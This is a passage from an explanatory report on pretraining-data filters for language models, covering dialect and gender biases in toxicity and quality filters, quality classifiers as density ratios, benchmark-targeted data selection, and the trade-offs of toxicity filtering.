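| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

Texts that the audit's dialect classifier scored higher were less likely to be in the dialect. The annotators read roughly 100 texts in each of the top and bottom score bands, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was trained on tweets, where such words may be a good clue to dialect, but on web pages they are often a sign of spam.

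Researchers commonly use a cutoff of 0.8 to be cautious, but in C4 this gives a less accurate sample than 0.5 does. Deas and colleagues used 0.8 to test 16 filters. The error rate may be different in RedPajama-v2, but some of those filters could have been correctly giving spam low scores.

Errors of this size could make a retention rate almost meaningless. Suppose only two in five documents labelled as African American English are really in the dialect. If a filter kept 58% of the labelled documents, it could have kept every document in the dialect and 30% of the others, or none in the dialect and 97% of the others.

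For C4, other evidence narrows this range by showing that the true loss was probably greater than the headline figure. The annotators found the dialect more often in texts the blocklist removed than in texts it kept. All 17 grammatical constructions that a separate tool detects, such as "He be driving", were less common after filtering.

More text in a dialect doesn't always mean better coverage of it. Of the C4 texts in which annotators found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The texts the blocklist kept were less often inappropriate or stereotyped than those it removed. Annotators still considered 28.9% of the texts it kept inappropriate for a model to produce, although they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

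An auditor can guard against such errors by having speakers label some documents from every score band, covering both kept and removed text. Calculating retention from the confirmed documents, weighted by band size, gives a much more trustworthy rate.

### Mentions of women and men

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how often filters remove mentions of people of different genders and origins. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl, found the names of people in them and matched the names to a database that gives each person's gender and origin. They then applied seven filters. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people born in former colonies or belonging to certain minorities in Western countries.

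| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
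| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers tend to remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the two quality filters do the opposite. Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples. The C4 word list, which had the largest effect of the five harm filters, lowers that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText quality filter raises it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the loss of women, but the OpenWebText filter's shift in the other direction is much larger.

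Part of the difference comes from subject matter. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the text flagged by the harm filters, but it wasn't among their five most common occupations in the full samples. A developer may want to remove pornography, but retention rates by gender can't show whether the filter also removed harmless pages about women. The method also covers only people notable enough to appear in the database, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

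Filters with the same purpose often removed different text. Of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. A quality filter was also a poor substitute for either harm filter. Its Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged (the paper's text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5%).

Outsiders can test a filter only if they know what it is. Dodge and colleagues could examine C4 because its makers had published the scripts for recreating it. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and describe a decline in this openness. Early models such as BERT relied on sources like Wikipedia and books without filtering for harm. Some later developers published their filters and data, but most recent reports give only a general description or none. The survey lists GPT-4,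 Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports don't mention filtering for harm. One exception is Dolma, whose developers also checked how their toxicity classifier treated different English dialects.

### A striking rate and what lies behind it

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a deployed system's prompts and answers. In its most extreme result, the C4 word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central America or its people, and two of the guardrails flagged more than 95% of them.

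These rates do not show that the word list would remove nearly every mention of Central America from the web. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. That can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates for sentences mentioning men would then total at least 100%, and they total only 77%. But the sentences were clearly not a normal sample, since the word list flagged 47% of those mentioning men, compared with about 2% of mentions of men removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study.

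Rates calculated only among flagged sentences can reverse the order of the groups. Suppose filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about Peruvians, all for sexual words, and 200 of 1,000 sentences about Swedes, half for sexual words. The word list then accounts for 100% of the flagged sentences about Peruvians and 50% of those about Swedes, even though the filters flag 20 times as many sentences about Swedes. The same problem affects the audit's finding that the word list flags mentions of transgender people (76.8%) more often than mentions of cisgender people (48.5%).

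The high rate for Central America comes almost entirely from sexual vocabulary. The other three filters flagged 0.2%, 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences, so the word list alone must have flagged at least nine in ten of them. The guardrails' agreement suggests that many of the sentences really were sexual, not just chance matches with a word on the list.

The paper gives no cause. One possibility is that the sentences came from a few adult sites that label people by nationality. The paper doesn't report how many sentences there were, but a rate of 0.2% requires at least 400. Twenty pages with 25 such sentences each could supply 500. The audit's Wilson intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would be too narrow if the sentences came from so few pages. Counting the separate websites and reading a few pages from each would probably show whether this is the cause.

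For the audit, two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and judged which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences; corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. These are likely to be harder than usual, so the 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often the filters are wrong on ordinary web text.

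The students' reasons are more informative than the percentage. They most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information (76 sentences) or a political viewpoint (54). Students gave reasons both to remove advertisements for sex work, as sexualised content, and to keep them, because they made sex workers' lives visible. Readers in an audit need to know what the data are for, or they will each apply their own goal.

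### Does missing text make a worse model?

Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing text from and about minorities would make models perform poorly on such text. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it.

Two papers from 2021 come closer to connecting missing text with worse performance. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Making models less toxic raised perplexity more on African American English than on White-aligned English, and the paper traces the problem to biased labels in the data used to define toxicity. But some detoxification methods steer the model as it writes instead of changing its training data, so only part of this evidence is about filtering.

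*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported results consistent with the earlier paper's for a model trained on data filtered for toxicity. The standard model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gap. The filtered model also had an advantage for people who write in the dialect, because human raters found its text less toxic, particularly when the prompt was in African American English. Comparing it with a standard model also can't fully separate the effect of losing particular text from the effect of having less text.

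Current models still handle African American English less well than standard American English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that it is harder for them to predict, whatever the model's family or size. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared social media posts in the two varieties, using only posts for which a model's answer stayed the same after translation out of the dialect and back. Depending on the model, the detected sentiment differed between the two varieties for 13% to 48% of these posts. Neither result isolates the effect of filters, because a dialect that people seldom write on public web pages would be scarce in the training data even without them.

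Strict filtering can also improve a model. In experiments with German text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small, high-quality selection consistently beat training once on a larger, less filtered mixture. However, standard benchmarks would probably not detect the loss of a dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, which rarely contain African American Language. A team that expects users to write in a dialect therefore needs test questions in that dialect as well as a retention rate for it.

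## Checking what a quality classifier actually rewards

A retention audit shows which pages a quality classifier removes, but it doesn't explain their low scores. Much of the explanation lies in how developers build the classifier. The usual method has three steps:

1. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar documents get similar numbers.
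2. Take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl, and train a classifier to tell which source each one came from. A document's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the reference set.
3. Score the crawl and keep the top-scoring share, often 10%.

Filtering with the classifier keeps the kinds of page that are most over-represented in the reference set compared with the crawl. These can be very different from the pages most typical of the reference set.

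### Why the score is a ratio

Let *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) be how common documents like *x* are in the reference set, and *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*) how common they are in the crawl. Half of the classifier's training documents come from each source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* came from the reference set is therefore

*s*(*x*) = ½*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) ÷ (½*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + ½*p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*)) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) ÷ (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*))

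Now write *r*(*x*) for the ratio *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*), and divide the top and bottom by *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*):

*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) ÷ (*r*(*x*) + 1)

This expression increases with *r*, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio. Training on unequal numbers of documents would change the scores but not the order. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, gives this derivation for an ideal classifier, whereas a real one only approximates the ratio.

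Suppose that all documents belong to one of three types:

| Type | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

A filter that keeps the top 5% of the crawl keeps all of type B and nothing else. It removes type A, the most common type in the reference set, because type A is nearly as common in the crawl as it is there. A team can check for this by applying its filter to reference documents held out from the classifier's training. In this example, the filter would reject 70% of the reference set used to build it.

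Loosening the filter doesn't reproduce the reference set's mix either. Keeping 45% of the crawl admits types A and B in their crawl proportions, so the result is 89% A and 11% B. To match the reference set, a team would have to keep all of type B, about 21% of type A and 6% of type C. This approach, called importance sampling, keeps each document with a probability proportional to its type's share of the reference set divided by that type's share of the crawl, instead of applying a cutoff.

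The example also shows how filtering should affect a model's ability to predict the reference set. If a model learns the mix of types in its training data perfectly, its loss (average prediction error) on the reference set is the average of −ln(*q*) over the documents in that set, where *q* is the share of the training data of the same type as the document.

| Share of crawl kept | A / B / C in what remains (%) | Loss on reference set |
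|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 / 5 / 55 | 1.48 |
| 70% | 57 / 7 / 36 | 1.28 |
| 56% | 71 / 9 / 20 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 80 / 10 / 10 | 1.26 |
| 46% | 87 / 11 / 2 | 1.50 |

Mild filtering removes surplus type C and lowers the loss. Once type C becomes rarer than in the reference set, the loss rises and soon exceeds the loss with no filter.

### Better answers, worse imitation

Real models follow the same U-shaped curve. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* trained 350-million-parameter models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. It tried five reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers to instructions, and KnowledgePile, a collection of web text on specialist subjects. Every selection was large enough to train a model without repeating data, so a shortage of text can't explain the results.

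Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest setting lowered accuracy, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised. But for four of the five reference sets, loss on the set first fell and then rose as selection became stricter. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the whole crawl. Loss and accuracy improved together only when the reference set was ARC-Easy's own questions.

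To find out why, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As selection tightened, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. Averaging the loss across all ten groups produces the U-shape. The highest-scoring group also seems to be the useful one for ARC-Easy, since fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it improved accuracy on that test, whereas fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

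The paper's explanation is that reference documents resembling the crawl are often poor, so the classifier in effect filters the reference set too. The paper describes the filter as giving extra weight to reference documents far from the crawl, but its formula supports a narrower claim. Documents above the threshold stay in their crawl proportions, so relative to the reference set, the filtered data over-represent documents that only just pass, as happens with type A when the filter keeps 45%. The benefit must therefore come mainly from excluding documents below the threshold, which fits the paper's title better than its description of the filter.

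A comparison with importance sampling supports this account. When OpenOrca was the reference set, importance sampling gave better predictions of OpenOrca than the ordinary filter but lower benchmark accuracy. When ARC-Easy's questions were the reference set, importance sampling gave better accuracy too, so imitating a reference set closely is worthwhile if that set is itself the goal.

The study first appeared in 2025, and the ICML 2026 version has a new title and a new main result, that filtered data can beat the reference set even when reference text is plentiful. For this experiment, the team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, much larger reference set. They then trained a second classifier on the new set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference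 set. Because that reference set was itself a fifth of the crawl, the experiment mostly compares a strict web filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection chosen as carefully as OpenOrca.

### Shortcuts and shuffled words

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two sources, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them learned to favour short documents. Changing which OpenOrca texts were used did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team also chose shorter crawl documents for training. The KnowledgePile classifier had no such preference, and most of the filters that Lucy and colleagues audited favoured long pages, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the training examples. Plotting score against length can reveal such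 a bias with little effort and without a trained language model.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also proposes a general test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner dataset should predict the dirtier one at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier dataset itself. This can happen because training is imperfect in practice and clean text can be easier to learn from. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model trained on the cleaner dataset could never predict the dirtier one better.

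The team first tried this on text whose quality it controlled by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of documents. Models trained on a less shuffled dataset usually predicted a more shuffled one better than models trained on the more shuffled dataset itself. The exception was models trained on text with no shuffling, which is unsurprising because they never saw a shuffled document. Fitted curves for models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggest that the pattern largely persists at larger scales, although the gap narrows as training data grows.

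Datasets selected with an OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When the team trained models on separate score bands, a model trained on a middle band predicted the top 5% of the data better than a model trained on that top 5%. The paper suggests that the middle bands may be more varied, and concludes that the score measures something closer to style or subject than to quality.

This test is demanding, and a filter that fails it can still be useful. Shuffling damages a document without changing its subject, but bands of web pages differ in subject as well as in how carefully they are written. A developer may want a filter because it favours certain subjects.

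### Aiming at the tests directly

Benchmarks already influence which subjects a quality classifier favours, because developers choose reference sets by their benchmark results. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared four reference sets by training 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of pages chosen with each. A mix of instruction-following data and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" gave the highest average score, 41.0. A mix resembling the one used for GPT-3 gave 37.5, Wikipedia gave 35.7 and a collection of pages linked from Reddit gave 34.7. The highest-scoring mix became the reference set for the widely used DCLM-Baseline dataset. Wikipedia has much higher editing standards than a forum, but answers to questions probably look more like the benchmark questions.

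In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, also at Apple, explicitly selected pretraining data to match a set of benchmarks. They ranked 10 million sampled web documents by similarity to each of the benchmarks' training questions. A document's score was its best rank for any question, so a page that closely matched one question scored higher than a page that loosely matched many. They then trained a fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents and used it to filter the whole pool.

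They trained more than 500 models and fitted curves relating accuracy to compute. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, a model needed 55% as much compute as with DCLM-Baseline's filter to reach the same average accuracy on those benchmarks, and 21% as much as with unfiltered data. On a second pool, Nemotron-CC, it needed about 40% as much as with DCLM-Baseline's filter. Removing web text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points, so copied test questions don't explain the gain.

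The improvement is very specific to the target. Each row in the table below shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data selected for one benchmark or for all ten. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and TriviaQA tests knowledge of facts.

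| Benchmark targeted | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting for HellaSwag left the model barely better than guessing on MMLU. The model's average score was also below the 56.0 that Mizrahi and colleagues report for a model trained without a filter. Targeting Wikipedia articles instead of benchmarks gave an average of 55.9, no better than using no filter, and targeting GitHub code gave 52.3.

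Targeting all ten benchmarks avoids most of these conflicts, but it can lower scores on other benchmarks. In larger runs of 1.4 trillion tokens each, Mizrahi and colleagues tested the models on 39 further benchmarks. The model aimed at the standard ten scored higher than DCLM-Baseline's model on those ten (66.5 to 64.8) but lower on the other 39 (44.2 to 46.3). A model aimed at the 39 scored 46.4 on them and still reached 65.0 on the standard ten.

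Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the 39 benchmarks come from the suite that the *DataComp-LM* team used to evaluate its filters. The team had therefore indirectly targeted many of them when it built DCLM-Baseline. This makes the reversal weaker evidence that targeting harms general ability, and stronger evidence that a filter improves whatever its developers measure.

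### Model size and the best threshold

Mizrahi and colleagues also varied how much of Nemotron-CC they kept. The best choice was the top 3% for training budgets below 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the top 10% at around 10<sup>22</sup> and the top 30% beyond 10<sup>23</sup>. Their fitted rule is

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.25</sup>

where *C* is the number of training operations and the model's size grows along with its data. Ten times the computing therefore calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much text. The shift was much slower when a model of fixed size simply trained for longer.

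The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the largest runs behind the curves used about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Applied literally, the rule implies keeping all of Nemotron-CC once training reaches about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but Mizrahi and colleagues caution that another formula might fit better as the share approaches 100%. Nemotron-CC has also already been cleaned, so keeping all of it isn't the same as using no filters.

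*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear relation between computing budget and the best threshold after accounting for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement. The two results may not conflict, because the largest model in that paper's list of training settings would have used about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues found a single best setting across most of the range up to that budget. Mohri and colleagues' experiments on repeated training also favour looser filters for large budgets.

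### What an educational score gains and loses

The ratio derivation doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu's filter, which has no reference set and instead imitates a language model's ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the model was Llama 3 70B, which rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Its instructions were to award points for features such as coherence, relevance to school curricula and exercises with solutions, and to focus on a level no higher than middle school so that it wouldn't favour technical pages. The filter's score therefore rewards whatever Llama 3 rated as suitable for schoolchildren.

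The developers tested the filter by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Training on the educational data instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. They say their threshold balances performance on knowledge and reasoning tests against performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, which suggests that a stricter threshold would have lowered accuracy on those other tests.

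Perplexity (lower is better) shows the trade-off across different kinds of writing:

| Text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
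| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Wikipedia's articles all follow the same editorial rules, yet the filter improved predictions for those on mathematics and worsened them for those on entertainment, so it must select for more than tidiness. The two rows for tweets show that predictions worsened greatly for informal writing in general, and somewhat more for the dialect that FineWeb-Edu almost entirely lacks.

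*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline, again using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens. It also tested mixtures of the two.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
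| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu did better than DCLM-Baseline on the science and knowledge tests and worse on the commonsense ones. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to DCLM-Baseline's more varied and conversational text. Some of the gaps could be chance. A mixture with the proportions reversed scored 39.0 on OpenBookQA, below both of its source datasets, which suggests that differences of a point or two on that test mean little. The four-point gaps on ARC and CommonsenseQA are more convincing. But these results compare two filters, so they don't show that FineWeb-Edu's filter lowers commonsense scores relative to unfiltered text.

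### Human judgement is a poor guide to a filter's usefulness

A team that considers benchmarks too narrow might check its filter against human readers instead, but the filter that agrees best with people may not select the data that produces the best benchmark scores. Li and colleagues had 16 people judge the quality of about 500 documents. The filter that agreed best with them was AskLLM, which prompts a language model to say whether a document would be useful for training. Its ROC-AUC was about 82%, meaning that it had about an 82% chance of scoring a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one (guessing would give 50%). Training on AskLLM's selection gave a benchmark average of 28.5, while training on data from filters that agreed less well with people gave averages above 31.

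In the main comparison, which used 1-billion-parameter models, a simple word-based classifier also came first, at 30.2. AskLLM scored 28.6. The unfiltered pool scored 27.5, and selecting pages by how many links lead to them lowered the score to 26.1.

The readers may have been right about the documents. People judge pages one at a time, and a page can be pleasant to read but add little to what a model has already learned from similar pages. The filters were also compared on benchmark scores, which the readers hadn't been asked to predict. If the goal were a model that writes well, the readers' judgements might have been a better guide.

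A classifier's accuracy is just as unreliable a guide to how useful its selected data will be. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing their simple classifier with a language model raised accuracy at recognising the target documents from 75.4% to 82.4%, but slightly lowered the benchmark average, from 62.2 to 61.6. They also trained a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. It was 99.5% accurate, but the data it selected gave a benchmark average of 59.7. That task is easy, perhaps because test questions have an obvious format, so the classifier may have learned little that helps it rank ordinary pages.

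### When a better benchmark score is enough

The best argument for quality classifiers is that they improve the abilities developers choose them to improve, often with little visible loss elsewhere. In their larger runs, Mizrahi and colleagues compared training on data chosen by DCLM-Baseline's filter with training on the pool it selects from. The filter raised MMLU from 54.6 to 63.1 and ARC-Easy from 77.8 to 81.4. Across all ten benchmarks, the largest decline was 1.2 points, on a test of factual questions, and HellaSwag hardly changed. A developer who wants a model with good academic knowledge has no reason to reject this filter just because its score measures a ratio or fails a test with shuffled words.

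Strict filtering may still leave enough text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that, with suitable changes to the training method, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger. This held across budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered data eventually give better results, but their result requires many passes over the larger pool too, so the two findings are compatible.

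Higher benchmark scores are good enough evidence if the benchmarks resemble the work the model will do and the team tests the filter at close to the planned size. Even then, the team should set aside some tests and not use them to choose the reference set or the threshold. A filter can look best on ten varied tests and come third on others, as the results on the 39 further benchmarks show. Setting aside whole kinds of task is safer than setting aside questions from the same test, because a filter aimed at a benchmark's training questions also raises scores on its test questions.

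Scores from a pretrained model can also mislead if fine-tuning changes how the filters rank. Li and colleagues checked whether choosing pages that resemble instructions would remove the benefit of later instruction training, and found that it did not. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive fine-tuning, and *The FineWeb Datasets* lists the lack of such tests as a limitation.

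For the charity described earlier, a higher ARC score would be fairly direct evidence that a filter helps with pupils' science questions. It would be almost no evidence that the filter helps with sorting helpline messages, whose style is probably closer to the Reddit posts and tweets that FineWeb-Edu's model predicted less well. A model that predicts such text less well may still sort messages just as accurately, particularly after fine-tuning on real ones, so the charity would have to measure sorting accuracy separately before relying on the filter for both uses.

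## Deciding whether to remove toxic text from pretraining data

The charity's two uses also conflict over toxic text. Pupils shouldn't receive insults or obscenities, but a helpline may need a model that recognises threats and abuse in messages. Both uses could start from the same pretrained model, so whoever filtered the pretraining data has already made part of the decision.

Four goals are at stake, and each needs its own measurement:

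- Toxic generation is how often a model produces insulting, threatening or obscene text.
- Toxicity detection is how well a model recognises such text when it is shown it.
- General ability covers unrelated tasks, such as answering questions.
- Ease of correction is how far later training or other adjustments can reduce toxic generation without damaging other abilities.

Developers also use the term "toxicity filter" for different things. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds. The developers of FineWeb and Llama 3 excluded websites on a blocklist, which removes pornography but does little about other abusive text. C4's developers used the word list described earlier, and Dolma's used classifiers for hateful and sexual content. The experiments below rely heavily on one classifier, Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw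 that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

### Filtering C4 at five thresholds

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on data that varied in age, sources, quality and toxicity. The toxicity runs started from a version of C4 made without its usual word-list filter, and the ordinary filter removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. One run instead used an inverse filter, which removed the documents that the ordinary filter would most favour, those scoring below 0.06.

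The team measured toxic generation by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts and checking whether Perspective scored any at 0.5 or more. Another test used prompts about gender, race and religion. The team measured detection by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing it on four sets of offensive and harmless text. The table shows average changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

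| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
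| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic generation a lot, while reducing performance on toxicity detection and question answering by a smaller amount. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 14% of the data and cut toxic generation by about a quarter. The word list cut toxic generation by a similar amount but removed 21% of the data.

At the strictest setting, most of the loss in detection came from DynaHate, a collection of text designed to be hard for classifiers. On one part of it, the chance that a model ranked a hateful text above a harmless one fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On Toxigen, which contains subtler statements about minority groups, that chance fell by less than a percentage point. The team fine-tuned every model for detection, but this evidently didn't make up for what the filter had removed. The exact size of the loss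 is less certain, because each configuration had only one training run. A filter that kept 60% of the Pile, a collection from 22 sources, lowered detection by 2.7%, about half as much as the similar cut to C4.

Filtering for quality had the opposite effects. The team used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and tried four thresholds. Question answering improved at all four, by 0.7% to 2.5%. Toxic generation rose at all four, by 7% to 11%, and detection improved at three. (One of the paper's captions describes detection as worse, which contradicts the numbers beneath it.) Toxic generation may have risen partly because books score highly for quality and also contain a lot of profanity and sex. That can't explain everything, since removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

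The paper gives two sets of results for unfiltered C4, which give a rough idea of how much such figures vary by chance. Average detection is almost identical in both, but the scores on one test differ by 1.9 points. The quality filter's increase in toxic generation shrinks to between 3% and 6% when measured against the other baseline. The toxicity filter's effect at the strictest setting hardly changes and is about −51%.

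### Less text, or less toxic text?

The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4, and the paper acknowledges that the decline in question-answering performance may be due to having less data. All the models trained for the same number of steps, on about 185 billion tokens according to the stated settings, so those with less data presumably repeated it more. A model trained on a random 61% of C4 would have shown whether the decline came from having less data or from removing toxic text in particular, but the team didn't train one.

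Other runs partly show whether the toxicity filter's effects came from having less text. Removing all code from the Pile left 80.9% of the data, and raised toxicity detection by 0.2% and toxic generation by 0.6%. Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 left a similar amount, 80.7%, but lowered detection by 1.6% and toxic generation by 26.7%. Code isn't a random sample, but the comparison suggests that the amount of text doesn't explain the effects on toxicity. For question answering, the strictest quality filter kept only 46% of C4 and still produced a slightly better model than the full dataset. This doesn't show how much of the toxicity filter's loss on question answering came from having less text.

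The inverse filter's results are harder to interpret. It gave the best detection of any toxicity filter, and the paper recommends inverse filters for models meant to handle toxic material. But removing the least toxic 8% of the data would have raised the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. That change may be too small to explain the whole improvement, particularly as question answering improved too. The removed pages may simply have been poor training material. The strictest quality filter also matched the inverse filter on detection (an average of 90.3 against 90.1) and led to less toxic generated text. The evidence for inverse filtering is therefore weaker than the evidence against strict toxicity filtering.

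### What an earlier experiment found about side effects

Two years earlier, DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* had reported on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on C4 after Perspective filtering. The strictest filter kept 22% of documents. The resulting model predicted held-out C4 text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters. Filtering raised its prediction error by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. Error also rose more for text about actresses than about actors, and among the ethnic groups tested, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans.

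The team also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. The system generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier judged safe. The table shows how often Perspective classified at least one of 25 final continuations as toxic.

| Method | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 41% | 17% |
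| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output filter worked better, even though Perspective was used both to select the training data and to score the results, which gave the training-data filter an advantage. An output filter also leaves the model's knowledge of toxic language intact for other uses. But it only protects people who use the model through the developer's system, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

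### Adding toxic text on purpose

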